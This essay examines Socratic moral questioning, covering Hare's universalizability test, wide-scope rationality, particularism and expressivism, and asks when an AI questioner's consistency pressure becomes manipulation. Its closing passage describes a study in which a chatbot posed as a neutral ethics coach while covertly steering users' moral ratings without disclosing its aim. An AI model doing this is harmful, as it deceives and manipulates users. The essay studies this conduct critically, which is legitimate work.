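# Consistency Pressure in AI-Led Socratic Moral Dialogue, and the Line Between Argument and Manipulation

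## Socratic questioning about moral views, and why it raises a question about manipulation

Socratic questioning is a way of examining people's views by asking them questions and following up on what their answers imply. It is named after Socrates, the Athenian philosopher who died in 399 BC. He left no writings, and readers know his method mainly from Plato's dialogues, where he asks people what courage, piety or temperance is and then finds problems with their answers. In the best-known form of this questioning, which scholars call the elenchus, Socrates gets someone to agree to several claims and then shows that they conflict with a view the person holds. The Greek word means "putting to the test" or "refutation", according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998).

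An AI system can now question people in much the same way. Some proposals for artificial moral advisors, which are AI systems that help people make moral judgments through advice or questions, favour questions because they leave the judgment to the user. But people tend to feel uncomfortable when they find that two of their convictions clash, and they have usually just committed themselves aloud in answer to questions someone else chose. Salespeople and propagandists know how to use that discomfort, the spoken commitment and the choice of questions to influence people.

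### The elenchus step by step

Consider someone who holds three views:

- (D) Eating dogs is wrong.
- (P) Eating pigs is permissible.
- (S) Dogs and pigs do not differ in any way that matters here.

In an elenchus, or Socratic cross-examination, a person first states a view, such as that eating pigs is not wrong. Through further questions, the questioner gets the person to agree that eating dogs is wrong and that no difference between dogs and pigs matters morally. Together, these two claims imply that eating pigs is wrong, which contradicts the original view. The questioner then asks the person to revise at least one of the three claims.

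The conflict depends on universalizability, the requirement that anyone who makes a moral judgment about one case make the same judgment about every case with the same relevant features. Given that requirement, a person can consistently hold any two of D, P and S, but not all three. The person can give up D, give up P, or give up S by finding a relevant difference, which is a feature that justifies judging two seemingly similar cases differently. Which view the person gives up determines the direction of revision.

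Plato's *Charmides* follows the same pattern. Charmides, a young man with a reputation for temperance, says that temperance is restraint. Socrates gets him to agree that temperance is always a fine thing and that restraint sometimes isn't. It follows that temperance is not restraint, and Charmides drops his definition.

Socratic exchanges follow two rules, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*. The partner must answer every question according to his own beliefs, and the partner, not the audience, judges the outcome. Socrates insists on the first rule. When the sophist Protagoras offers to let a claim stand "if you want", Socrates refuses, because he wants to test the two of them and not an "if". Davidson, in *Plato's Philosopher*, finds this surprising, since a logician can study an inconsistent set of claims that no one believes. The classicist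 Gregory Vlastos's explanation is that Socrates wants to find out both how people ought to live and whether the person in front of him is living that way. A refutation therefore bears on how the partner lives as well as on what he said. The encyclopedia notes that an elenchus, or Socratic refutation, usually ends in the partner's discomfiture, and it derives the word from one for shame.

### What a contradiction proves

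Vlastos also stated the logical difficulty that has occupied scholars of Socrates since 1983. Wolfsdorf's survey *Socratic philosophizing* (2020) sets out the argument. Socrates often ends by declaring his partner's thesis false, but he has shown only that it is inconsistent with premises his partner happened to grant. Those premises are, in Vlastos's phrase, "logically unsecured within the argument", because the partner agreed to them and nobody gave a reason for them. Charmides could have gone back and said that restraint is always fine after all. Vlastos asked how Socrates can then claim to have proved the thesis false, and called this the problem of the elenchus.

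In the dogs and pigs example, the questioner can prove that the person's three views conflict: eating dogs is wrong (D), eating pigs is not wrong (P), and dogs and pigs do not differ in any way that matters morally (S). A questioner who then says that eating pigs is wrong has added their own judgment that D and S are more likely to be true than P. Someone else could start from the same three answers and conclude that eating dogs is not wrong.

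*The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth* (Potter, 1993) discusses a passage of Plato's *Protagoras* in which Socrates sets out two conflicting statements and rightly asks which to renounce, but then answers the question himself by rejecting Protagoras's statement. The choice matters because a person can become more consistent by giving up a true view to keep a false one. Davidson observes that some of anyone's beliefs are almost certainly false and nobody knows which, so making them consistent may reduce a person's knowledge as easily as increase it.

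Vlastos thought at first that Socrates could solve this problem with two assumptions. The first is that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation, so if a partner keeps the false belief by dropping a premise, Socrates can always find another conflict. The second is that Socrates' own moral beliefs, after years of testing, are consistent. Together these imply that all his moral beliefs are true, so he can trust any moral premise he shares with his partner. Few scholars accepted this. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith objected that Socrates could never have learned the first assumption from experience, because the elenchus reveals only that beliefs are inconsistent, not which of them is true. Potter adds that a person might reject the one true belief that contradicted a false one, leaving the false belief in a consistent set.

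Richard Kraut denied that there was a problem, because every argument has premises it doesn't argue for, and some premises are compelling at face value. That seems right, and it means that an argument from D and S against P is no worse than other arguments, provided D and S are plausible. In reply, Vlastos conceded part of this. He now said that, outside the *Gorgias*, Socrates does what other philosophers do and picks premises so reasonable, and so well entrenched in his partner's thinking, that he runs no serious risk of the partner taking them back to save the thesis.

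An entrenched belief is not necessarily a reasonable one, because entrenchment is a fact about the partner's psychology. Somebody who lives with a dog is unlikely to give up D, so a questioner who knows about the dog can roughly predict where the conversation will end, whether or not D is true.

Hugh Benson draws the most modest conclusion, that the partner can learn only that he contradicts himself, because the rules require him to believe the thesis as sincerely as the premises. Benson thinks Socrates aims first to show people that they lack the knowledge they thought they had. On this reading, an honest questioner would stop once the person sees the conflict among D, P and S, and would let them decide how to resolve it.

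### Whether the questions uncover beliefs or form them

So far we have assumed that the person already held the three views before anyone compared them. In *The Morality of Common Sense*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Krishna (2014) doubts that this was true of Socrates' partners. "What do I believe?" can mean "What is it that I believe?", which a person answers by discovery, or "What am I to believe?", which a person answers by making up their mind. Krishna argues that Socrates is asking the second question.

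Part of the evidence comes from Charmides' next attempt to define temperance. Socrates tells him to look into himself, see what effect temperance has on him, and say what it must be. But Plato hints that Charmides is suffering from hangovers, so he may not have much temperance to observe. Charmides answers that temperance makes people ashamed and bashful, and so it must be modesty. He has formed this belief on the spot, by inference from an observation about people in general.

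S looks like a belief of this kind. Many people who eat pork and keep dogs may never have considered whether the two animals differ in a way that matters. They have habits, affections, some disgust, and perhaps a vague memory of reading that pigs are clever. When a questioner asks them directly, they say "I suppose not", and now they hold S. Their answer introduces a contradiction among their stated beliefs, which the questioner helped create.

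It is harder to say how much the questioning contributed to the conflict. Krishna does not think that such answers are arbitrary, because they express some of the person's existing dispositions to approve of some things and recoil from others. The conflict therefore has some basis in what the person already felt. But a person's dispositions can favor different answers, and a question may bring out one disposition before the person has considered the others. The person who said "I suppose not" might have said "well, dogs live with us" if the questions had been different or had come in another order.

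As Krishna acknowledges, demanding that people make up their minds can be presumptuous or even intellectually injurious. The demand also turns "I don't know", which may be an entirely correct report of someone's beliefs, into a refusal to decide. Socrates compared himself to a midwife of ideas, but he seldom lets anyone refuse. John Beversluis, who wrote a book defending the people Socrates questioned, lists the "psychologically manipulative tactics" Socrates uses to get reluctant people to agree: leading questions, mock flattery, shaming, appeals to the bystanders, and threats to leave.

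Krishna's defence rests on willing participation. In an Oxford tutorial, a student defends an essay against a tutor. By defending a claim, she gives the tutor permission to attack it, even if she was unsure of it when she wrote it. Similarly, a chess player who reluctantly moves his bishop and exposes his queen can't expect his opponent to spare it. The tutor also takes a risk, since a good tutor may change their own mind.

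This method works for people who know they are taking part in it. Krishna notes that the student comes willingly and has had up to a week to prepare. Few of Socrates' partners could say the same, and neither could someone who asked a chatbot for a pork recipe and was then asked moral questions about dogs.

### Why some questions may need a second person

But if left alone, that cook might never examine P. The philosopher Agnes Callard uses this difficulty to defend Socratic conversation in *Open Socrates* (2025). Some questions, which she calls untimely, occur to people only after they have already answered them. In an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, also titled *Open Socrates*, her example is what makes someone a good mother. By the time a mother asks this, she is already raising a child according to some answer, and because she relies on that answer, she will think it correct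 and approve it without scrutiny. People who have eaten pork since childhood are in the same position with P. W. W. Norton's summary of the book traces such ready-made answers to bodily desire and social conformity.

Callard's remedy is to divide the work between two people. Believing truths and avoiding falsehoods are separate aims that interfere with each other, since the surest way to avoid error is to believe nothing. People also find it easy to admit that they were wrong but very hard to admit that they are wrong now, a point from her text that one online *Book Review* highlights. Kirkus Reviews' *Open Socrates* summarises the method as one person pursuing truth while the other tries to avoid error. The person asserts P, and the partner looks for what is wrong with it.

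The economist Robin Hanson, who hosts the podcast with Callard, objected that everyone who has thought about fundamental questions has done so while living among other people and talking to them, and asked what her claim adds. Callard answered that she means a quite specific format. She also allowed that practised philosophers learn to simulate a partner in their own heads, though never as well as the real thing. That concession weakens her claim that nobody can inquire into such questions alone, but only for people with philosophical training, which most people lack.

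Callard's argument gives people a reason to want a challenger, but it doesn't specify which of their answers the challenger should question. A questioner might raise someone's inconsistencies about meat but not those about charity or war, choosing by a rule the person doesn't know. This selective questioning could follow Callard's format at every step and still steer the person's views. The partners in her format also take turns challenging each other's answers, whereas an AI system that only asks questions never gives an answer for the user to challenge.

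### Two descriptions of one exchange

The conversation about dogs and pigs can be described in two ways. One is as reasoning. The person held inconsistent views. The questioner said nothing false and gave no instructions, and the person gave every answer, saw the conflict and decided what to do about it. They now understand their own position better, and might not have reached that understanding alone.

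An early version of the other description appears in Plato's *Republic*, where Adeimantus tells Socrates that nobody can answer his arguments but that his listeners still feel cheated. They suspect that each question led them slightly astray because they are less skilled at arguing than he is, and that the small errors added up until their original views were overturned. Adeimantus compares them to weak draughts players whom a better player has left with no move, but he doesn't identify a particular false step. The person in the example might similarly say that they gave up P because contradicting themselves was unpleasant (psychologists speak of cognitive dissonance), because they had already said S aloud and did not want to take it back, and because the questioner had never asked what makes dogs different.

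The same ten-minute Socratic dialogue can be accurately described as both argument and manipulation. The question is which features make it argument and which make it manipulation when an AI system asks the questions and decides which conflicts among a person's moral views to show them.

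## How the universalizability test works and which answers it leaves open

The three views about dogs and pigs conflict only if like cases call for like judgments. The standard modern account of that requirement comes from the British philosopher R. M. Hare, who argued in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that it is part of the logic of moral language. On his view, someone who calls one act wrong and an exactly similar act permissible has made a logical mistake, much like someone who calls one tomato red and denies that another of exactly the same colour is red. The principle runs as follows:

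> If x ought to do F because x has the universal properties G, then anyone who has G ought to do F.

A universal property is one that a person can describe without mentioning any particular individual. Being owed money by someone who won't pay is a universal property, but being Richard Hare is not. If someone says that a certain creditor ought to sue without adding a "because," we can't conclude anything about other creditors, since we don't know what about this creditor's situation calls for a lawsuit.

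### The debtor case

Hare's main example involves three people. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors have their debtors put in prison. B is thinking of doing this to A. If B simply decides to jail A, there may be nothing to say to him, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* points out. Hare's argument starts when B claims that he ought to do it. Lemasters, in *Hare on Universalizability*, sets out the steps:

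1. B judges that he ought to have A jailed, because A will not pay.
2. By universalizability, B must also accept that anyone in his position ought to have the debtor jailed.
3. C is in that position towards B. So B must accept that C ought to have him jailed.
4. Hare holds that moral judgments are prescriptive, which means that sincerely accepting "C ought to do this" includes accepting "let C do this". So B must accept "let C put me in prison".
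5. B does not want to go to prison and cannot sincerely accept that.
6. B therefore has to withdraw the judgment he started with.

B has now given up the claim that he ought to jail A. He has not established that he ought *not* to, and he could still think the matter is morally indifferent. Hare himself says that people can use the argument to reject a moral judgment but not to establish one.

The argument also works if B owes nobody anything, because B can consider an imaginary case in which he is the debtor. Hare asks B what he *does* say, here and now, about a case in which he is in A's position, so B has two present opinions to reconcile. If someone instead asked B what he *would* say if he were A, B could answer that he would certainly object, but that he isn't A and this is not his opinion now.

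In the dogs and pigs argument, the person has already said that eating pigs is permissible (P), so they contradict themselves if they also accept that eating dogs is wrong (D) and that no difference between the animals matters (S). The argument doesn't depend on what the person wants, or on Hare's claim that moral judgments are prescriptive, which few philosophers now accept.

Some philosophers also reject universalizability. Alasdair MacIntyre objected that people sometimes make moral judgments for themselves alone. A pacifist may say "I ought not to fight" and refuse, on moral grounds, to criticise people who do. MacIntyre concluded that Hare had mistaken one kind of morality, the liberal kind that holds everyone to the same standard, for the logic of all morality. Don Locke, who also criticised Hare, answered that people can think an act wrong without blaming the person who does it. If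 MacIntyre is right, a questioner who insists on one standard for everybody is introducing their own moral view. But his examples involve different people facing the same choice. In the dogs and pigs example, one person is judging what the same diner may eat on two occasions, so an exemption for personal conscience doesn't remove the conflict.

### Which answers are consistent

Hare considers the ways B might escape the argument. B could use "ought" without applying it to similar cases, but then, Hare says, he is no longer justifying himself morally. He could decline to make any moral judgment about jailing debtors, and logic does not require him to make one. But if he freely judges other people's conduct and won't judge his own, Hare can ask him what principle separates the cases. B could also accept the conclusion and say that C should jail him too. Hare calls such a person a "fanatic",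 meaning someone so committed to an ideal that he accepts the harm it does him. Finally, B could point to a difference between A's debt and his own.

The person in the dogs and pigs example has similar options. Accepting S commits them to the same verdict on both animals, while rejecting it lets them consistently give any pair of verdicts.

| What the person revises | What the person then holds | What a questioner can reasonably ask next |
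|---|---|---|
| Drops P | Eating either animal is wrong | Does the same go for cows, chickens and fish? |
| Drops D | Eating either animal is permissible | Does the person still accept this about a neighbour's dog that has just died? |
| Rejects S | Eating dogs is wrong, eating pigs is permissible, and a relevant difference explains why | Does that difference count in other cases too? |
| Suspends judgment | For example, the two animals stand or fall together, but the person doesn't know which | What would help to settle it? |

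People can also combine these. Someone might decide that eating either animal is wrong but eating a dog is worse, which means dropping both P and S.

To suspend judgment consistently, a person needs to be unsure about at least two of the three claims. If they are unsure only about P and still affirm D and S, they are refusing to draw an obvious conclusion from their own beliefs, because D and S together imply that eating pigs is wrong. A person who keeps D, for instance, can say that they don't know whether pigs are relevantly different and therefore don't know whether eating them is wrong.

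People have even more consistent answers available if they can express degrees of confidence. Because at most two of D, P and S can be true, a person's confidence in the three should add up to no more than 200 per cent. Someone who is 60 per cent sure of each is consistent, with a total of 180, but someone who is 80 per cent sure of each is not, with a total of 240. A questioner who accepts only yes or no will hear three yeses from both people and wrongly find a contradiction in the first person's views.

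### When a difference is relevant and when it is an excuse

Hare expected most people in B's position to appeal to the facts and argue that their case is different. No two cases are alike in every respect, so B will always find some difference. Hare therefore has B imagine a case with all the same features but the roles reversed. B may count a feature as relevant only if he is prepared to count it when other people have it. If B says that A deserves prison because A wasted the money, B has to accept that he would deserve prison too if he had wasted C's money.

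A relevant difference can still be very specific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Hare with separating two ideas that Aristotle and Kant had conflated. A principle is universal if it refers to no individuals, and general if it covers a wide class of acts. "Always give true evidence on oath" is much less general than "always tell the truth", but it is just as universal. Similarly, "it's wrong to eat animals that people have bred for thousands of years as companions" is narrow but still universal. "It's wrong to eat Rex" would fail the test unless the reason is something about Rex that would also matter in another dog.

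Locke objected that Hare's requirement seems to collapse into the "shattering triviality" that cases are alike unless they are different. He has a point. Having a curly tail is a universal property, so the form of the principle allows someone to say that a curly tail makes pigs edible. Their own beliefs rule this out, because they would not eat a curly-tailed dog or spare a straight-tailed pig. The test therefore depends on the person's own judgments about further cases, and it catches features that people bring up only when it suits them.

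Hare's universalizability test doesn't detect sincere moral mistakes. Someone who thinks that skin colour matters morally, and who would sincerely accept the same treatment if their own skin were a different colour, passes it. A difference is relevant only if it justifies judging two cases differently, and being willing to apply it everywhere doesn't show that it does. Whether a history of companionship justifies treating dogs and pigs differently is a moral question that the questioner and the person being questioned still have to argue about.

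Even checking a stated reason can go wrong. Suppose the person says dogs are different because they are our companions, and the questioner asks whether it would be all right to eat a stray that nobody loves. If the person says no, companionship isn't the *only* thing that makes eating a dog wrong for them, but it could still be one of the things. Asking about a pet pig is a better check, because someone who thinks companionship matters ought to think it matters there too.

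### Wide and narrow scope

If the person can find no relevant difference and still holds D, P and S, they should presumably change something. Philosophers disagree about how to state that "should", and the two main ways give a questioner very different powers.

On the narrow-scope reading, if you accept D and S, rationality requires you to reject P. On the wide-scope reading, rationality requires you not to hold D, S and P together. Jonathan Way's *The Normativity of Rationality*, an introduction to this debate, describes a problem for narrow-scope requirements that arises if people ought to do whatever rationality requires. In its example, someone intends to get a job and believes that the only way to get it is to assassinate the main rival. A narrow-scope requirement to take the necessary means would imply that this person should intend to kill the rival. A wide-scope requirement implies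 only that they should not intend to get the job and hold that belief without also intending the killing, so they can comply by giving up on the job.

The narrow-scope reading gives odd results in the case of dogs and pigs. D and S would require the person to reject P, P and S would require rejecting D, and D and P would require rejecting S. All three requirements apply at once, so the person would have to abandon all three views when abandoning one would be enough. The wide-scope reading avoids this by leaving open which view to give up. A questioner who says "you've agreed to D and S, so you have to give up P" is applying one narrow-scope requirement and ignoring the other two, which apply equally.

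The wide-scope reading has its own problem, which Niko Kolodny and Mark Schroeder have pressed. It treats every way of escaping a conflict as equally good, though some are plainly worse. A person who believes they should visit their mother but doesn't intend to could restore coherence by forming the intention or by dropping the belief, but only forming the intention looks like a rational response. Similarly, someone who suddenly decides that dogs and pigs differ, because the alternative is giving up bacon, has satisfied the wide-scope requirement without reasoning well. Defenders of wide scope reply that other principles explain what is wrong with such escapes. That seems right for moral beliefs, where it also matters how good the person's grounds are for each of D, P and S. If so, the demand for consistency doesn't determine which of the three to give up.

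Kieran Setiya imagines someone who intends to smoke, believes that this requires buying cigarettes, and is psychologically unable to drop either attitude. This person can be coherent only by intending to buy cigarettes. If people should take the only available means of doing what they should, then the smoker should intend to buy them, which is the narrow-scope conclusion again. Way notes that this kind of reasoning, from ends to the means they require, applies to practical matters and not to beliefs. It therefore doesn't show that a dog owner who can't imagine giving up D, and who sees no difference between the animals, should reject P. Being unable to stop believing that eating dogs is wrong is not evidence that it is wrong.

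### Why be consistent at all?

Kolodny also asks the more basic question of what reason people have to comply if rationality requires them to avoid certain combinations of attitudes. One answer is that consistency helps them achieve other things they should achieve. But it may not help in a particular case, and forming a coherent plan doesn't help the would-be assassin achieve anything he should. Another answer is that nobody could have beliefs and intentions without being coherent, but people are incoherent all the time. Perhaps a general *disposition* to be consistent is useful or necessary. Kolodny doubts even that, and a useful disposition still would not give people a reason to remove every particular conflict.

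Kolodny finds it hard to believe that "psychic tidiness" is worth having for its own sake, as pleasure, friendship and knowledge are. He calls the opposing view the "Myth of Formal Coherence" in the abstract of *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?*. John Broome, one of the main defenders of wide-scope requirements, has reached a similar position. His *Normative requirements* distinguished what rationality requires of people from what they have reason to do, and in *Is rationality normative?* (2007) he reported finding no satisfactory argument that the requirements supply reasons.

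Nadeem Hussain and Nicholas Southwood think that this sets the wrong standard. They argue that the reasons to be rational may be internal to rationality, just as the reasons to be moral may be internal to morality and fail to move a committed egoist. Way answers that we can at least say what some moral reasons are. For example, the fact that a lunch belongs to someone else is a reason not to take it. It is much less clear what the comparable reason to be consistent would be.

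Inconsistency still matters despite Kolodny's doubt. If D, P and S can't all be true, somebody who holds all three has at least one false belief, and anybody who cares about being right has a reason to look for it. That is a reason to examine the three views, not to resolve the conflict as quickly as possible. Davidson warns that a person can lose knowledge by becoming consistent. If exactly one of the three views is false, for example, someone who drops one at random has a two-in-three chance of giving up a true belief and keeping the false one.

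The usual notion of coherence may be too thin. In *Coherence and Incoherence*, Risberg and Fogal (2025) argue that attitudes can be free of incoherence without being coherent, since a random collection of unrelated beliefs contains no conflict. They think coherent attitudes must support one another. By that standard, a person who answers the questioner with an arbitrary difference between dogs and pigs has escaped the contradiction but still lacks a coherent view.

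### The particularist objection

S is the hardest of the three views to establish, and moral particularists give a reason to think it is harder than it looks. Particularists deny that morality consists of principles that apply in every situation. The best known of them, Jonathan Dancy, argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. For example, having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him, but it may be no reason at all if he stole the book from a library.

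Questioners usually argue for S by pointing out that dogs and pigs are both intelligent, both feel pain, and both form attachments. If Dancy is right, these similarities are not enough to establish S. Intelligence could count more against eating a dog than against eating a pig, because something else about the case changes how much it counts. The objection also weakens the method of checking a proposed difference against other cases. If someone thinks companionship matters for dogs, but finds that it makes no difference to their view of some other animal, it may still matter for dogs.

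A particularist can still agree that D, P and S are inconsistent, because S rules out every difference that matters, including differences in how features combine. The disagreement is over how anyone could know S. But "it just counts differently here" is not an adequate answer, because B could say that about his debt. If a feature's weight changes between cases, something must explain the change, as the theft does for the borrowed book, and a questioner can fairly ask what it is. The person may need time to work it out, and a comparison of two or three shared features does not show that no explanation exists.

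### Principles against verdicts

A questioner can also use a principle to get from dogs to pigs. The person says that eating dogs is wrong, the questioner suggests that this must be because killing intelligent animals for food is always wrong, and the person agrees. The principle conflicts with P. Should the person trust the principle or their verdict about pigs?

*Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium* (Lerner and Leslie, 2013) argues against favouring the principle by default. The argument relies on the difference between generics and universal generalizations. "Ducks lay eggs" is a generic, and it is true even though male ducks lay none. "All ducks lay eggs" is a universal generalization, and the males make it false. People often accept the false universal because they are judging the true generic instead. Lerner and Leslie think the same thing happens with moral principles.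 "Lying is wrong" can be true even if it's fine to lie to a murderer about where the victim is hiding, but "lying is always wrong" cannot. Someone who finds the universal principle obvious may be responding to the generic.

The clearest evidence comes from children. In an experiment by Leslie and Susan Gelman, four-year-olds saw pictures of eight imaginary animals with a made-up name, such as "gorps". Six had curly hair and two did not. The children agreed that "all *these* gorps" had curly hair on 21 per cent of trials, but they agreed that "all gorps" did on 51 per cent, even though they could see the exceptions. The adults in the study did not make this mistake. Lerner and Leslie suggest that people think in generics by default and that adults fall back on this when a task is demanding, which would account for adults who agree that all ducks lay eggs. These findings are fairly far from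 adults' considered moral principles, but the argument does fit what happens in quick questioning. A person who says "yes, I suppose that's always wrong" may well mean only that it is usually wrong, or wrong unless there is some special reason.

They argue only against the idea that moral principles deserve trust simply because they seem obvious or because people feel sure of them. A principle can still earn trust by explaining many of a person's other judgments. Verdicts on cases are not very secure either. Peter Singer has suggested that they may come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs that once helped a group to survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* adds that judgments about imaginary cases shift with the order in which people meet them, even among professional philosophers. So the person has no general rule for choosing between a principle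 and P, but does have a good reason not to let the questioner treat a hasty "always" as a fixed point.

### Reasoning from one case to another

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar think that people can reason well about moral conflicts without any principle. *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012) and their later papers set out this view, and *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo 2019) describes it in detail. Their main example is a true story from the Second World War. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter fleeing the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door, snow-blind and close to death. The family began to nurse him, but the mother concluded with great reluctance that they had to give him up, because the Nazis would murder them all if they found him. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one at their door. The idea of that family surrendering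 Marius repelled her. She could see no relevant difference between the two young men, so she changed her mind about Jan.

Campbell and Kumar break this kind of reasoning into five steps. Singer's comparison between a child drowning in a nearby pond and a child starving abroad shows how they go:

1. People react quickly to both cases. They feel that they must save the drowning child and that they need not give money to save the starving one.
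2. Slower thinking notices that the cases are similar and looks for a difference, such as distance. People then check whether distance seems to matter.
3. If it doesn't, they feel the inconsistency and want to resolve it.
4. They either revise the reaction that now seems less tenable or propose another difference, for instance that many other people could save the starving child.
5. A new difference calls for a new case. Singer puts a crowd of idle bystanders around the pond, and the process starts again.

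This model describes well how a careful conversation about dogs and pigs might go, and it avoids some of the problems above. Lerner and Leslie's argument doesn't apply to it because nobody has to accept a universal principle. It also suits particularists better than most methods do, since people compare whole cases. Particularists are less likely to accept the fifth step, where adding bystanders to the pond is supposed to show whether bystanders matter to famine relief. Paulo accepts the model for conflicts between similar cases but thinks moral reasoning also has to produce more abstract norms, because many moral problems don't begin with a conflict.

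Campbell and Kumar also offer a reply to Kolodny, which is that people want to feel they have integrity, and others need to be able to predict and trust them. Someone who didn't care about treating like cases alike would be a poor parent and an unreliable ally. These benefits are real, but they come from being consistent in general and in ways that other people depend on. Eating pork while keeping a dog, for example, hardly ever makes someone's friends trust them less. The better reason to reconsider a conflict like that one is that one of the views must be false.

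Their third step bears on manipulation because, in this model, people fully understand an inconsistency only once they feel it. If so, discomfort is a normal part of moral reasoning, and feeling it in a Socratic conversation is not a sign of manipulation. Campbell and Kumar describe their psychological evidence as tentative. Even if they are right, people can learn from the feeling that two of their reactions clash, but not which one to change. Marius's mother might have answered, just as consistently, that a family in Oslo would have to give him up too, terrible as that was. Paulo points out that the outcome also depended on the family seeing Jan, a fellow Norwegian, as one of their own.

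### What the questioner may ask and may not conclude

Once someone has accepted D, P and S, a questioner is entitled to point out that they can't all be true, and to ask which one the person doubts most and what supports each. If the person says that dogs are companions, it is fair to ask about pet pigs, and to ask again if the person goes on eating pork while condemning people who eat dogs.

As with Socrates' refutations, the conflict alone does not show which view is false, so a questioner who wants to conclude that eating pigs is wrong needs arguments for D and S. A person's failure to name a difference between the cases also does not prove that there is none. Hare asked only that B produce a principle separating the two cases "or at least admit the existence of" one, and people can often tell cases apart before they can say how. An unstated difference is a weak defence, but it becomes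 more believable if the person sorts pet pigs, strays and farmed rabbits consistently, and less believable if every new case needs a new exception.

Consistency does not require the person to give any verdict, just as Hare's argument could not make B give one on A's debt.

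## Whether pressing an inconsistency is reasoning if moral judgments are attitudes

So far, the best reason to reconsider D (eating dogs is wrong), P (eating pigs is permissible) and S (no difference between the animals matters) has been that at least one of them must be false. But some philosophers doubt that moral judgments are ordinary beliefs. According to expressivism, moral judgments express attitudes such as approval or plans, and do not primarily describe facts. On this view, a person who says "eating dogs is wrong" is roughly expressing opposition to eating dogs.

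If moral judgments are attitudes, the questioner's position is awkward. Two people arguing about when something happened are both trying to get the date right, but two people arguing about whether eating pork is wrong would be trying to change each other's attitudes, as an advertiser does. *The Very Idea Of Ethical Arguments* (2014) quotes Michael Smith, a critic of such theories, who held that moral argument makes sense only if moral judgments can be true or false.

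### Stevenson on reasons and persuasion

In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), the American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson wrote that the main use of ethical judgments is "to create an influence". In his view, when you tell a man that he oughtn't to steal, you want him to disapprove of stealing, and the reasons you give are "simply a means of facilitating your influence". His other example is a munition maker who declares that war is good. If he found that few people approved of war, he might insist more strongly, because there would be more minds to change.

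Stevenson distinguished two kinds of disagreement. People disagree in belief when their beliefs can't both be true, and in attitude when their attitudes can't both be satisfied, as when two friends want to dine together at different restaurants. Most moral disputes involve both. In a wage dispute described in *Facts and Values* (Stevenson, 1963), the union and the company may disagree about the cost of living, but the argument usually ends when they agree on the wage, even if they still disagree about prices. The attitudes also determine which facts are relevant. What wages were fifty years ago is irrelevant because hearing about it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude now.

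Stevenson's *Ethics and Language* (1944) divides the verbal means of changing attitudes into two groups, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. "Reason" covers statements of fact that a speaker thinks likely to alter someone's attitudes. "Persuasion" covers all other uses of words for that purpose, including metaphor, tone of voice, repetition and emotionally loaded terms. One persuasive technique is to redefine a word while keeping its emotional charge. A questioner who says that real integrity means treating dogs and pigs alike is using this technique. The user wants to have integrity and may not notice that the word's meaning has changed.

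Pointing out a contradiction falls under Reason. If someone says that lying is always wrong but doesn't mind a particular lie, showing them the conflict gives them something to correct. The question "How would you feel in their place?" is harder to classify. It can count as Persuasion because it may affect a person's feelings without giving them any new facts. Yet Hare's argument with the creditor depends on a similar question, as did Marius's appeal to his mother.

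Stevenson defines a reason very broadly, by the effect a speaker expects a statement to have, even if the statement is false. His colleague Richard Brandt objected that this definition also makes the wrong things relevant. Suppose a man turns against socialised medicine because supporting it would get him thrown out of his favourite club. On Stevenson's account, Brandt said, that consideration is as ethically relevant as any other. Stevenson answered that to call a reason irrelevant is to judge that it *ought not* to influence someone. He was willing to make such judgments himself, but his theory only described how people argue.

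That is a fair defence of the theory, but it means Stevenson's two groups don't separate argument from manipulation. An AI system could truthfully tell a user that their friends would think less of them for eating pork. That would count as Reason if the system's designers expected it to work. Martin Luther King's repeated "I have a dream", one of the encyclopedia's examples, counts as Persuasion, though few people would call it manipulative.

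Stevenson saw moral discussion as more than each side trying to move the other. He says that each of the two diners is normally also willing to revise his own preference. He later argued that people who say "many things that meet with my approval may not be right" signal that they are prepared to change their minds, which gives the other person hope of a two-way discussion.

### Hare on telling and getting

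R. M. Hare agreed with Stevenson that moral judgments do more than describe, but thought Stevenson had confused telling someone to do something with getting them to do it, a distinction Hare drew in *The Language of Morals* (1952). If you tell someone to shut the door, you answer the question "What shall I do?" and leave them to act on the answer or ignore it. Getting them to shut it may take an order, a bribe or a threat. Likewise, telling someone that a train has left differs from getting them to believe it. Hare thought that moral judgments tell people what to do. He worried that if philosophers described them as attempts to persuade, people would hear every moral judgment as propaganda and guard against it.

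Philosophers now usually explain this objection by separating what a speaker does *in* saying something from what the speaker hopes to bring about *by* saying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman whose listeners like to annoy her by doing the opposite of what she asks. She wants the window open, so she says "Keep the window closed." She has still told them to keep it closed, and she would contradict herself if she also told them to open it, but her plan is not contradictory.

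Hare used the distinction to show that logic applies to moral language even if moral judgments are not factual. For example, "take all the boxes to the station" and "this is one of the boxes" imply "take this to the station". He analysed decisions similarly. Someone who decides not to say something because it is false combines a principle, such as "never say what is false", with the fact that this statement is false. Facts alone don't guide anyone. In *Objective Prescriptions*, Hare points out that a cleaner who is told "the stairs are dirty" fetches a brush only because the house has a standing order to clean dirty stairs. So when a questioner mentions that pigs are clever, that fact bears on what to eat only through some principle about clever animals, and it is fair to ask whether the user accepts that principle.

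Hare even held that moral statements can be true and that people can know them to be true, and he wrote that he got "extremely cross" when people said he denied this. He therefore did not have to accept Smith's choice between accepting moral truth and treating moral argument as pointless.

### A sound question asked for its effect

Hare's distinction between telling someone to do something and getting them to do it answers the charge that moral argument is propaganda by its nature. But a particular arguer may still be using propaganda, because a person can do both at once. The woman at the window, for example, tells her listeners one thing in order to get them to do another.

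The same is true of asking questions. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to discuss an immoral event with a user who had already rated it from 1 to 9. They described the chatbot as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" but also told it to "subtly influence" the rating. It was to push ratings below 5 up, ratings above 5 down, and ratings of exactly 5 in a random direction. To push a rating up, it could raise serious considerations such as foreseeable harm and irreversible consequences, but only through questions and comparisons, and without judging the user. It was never to state which way it was pushing.

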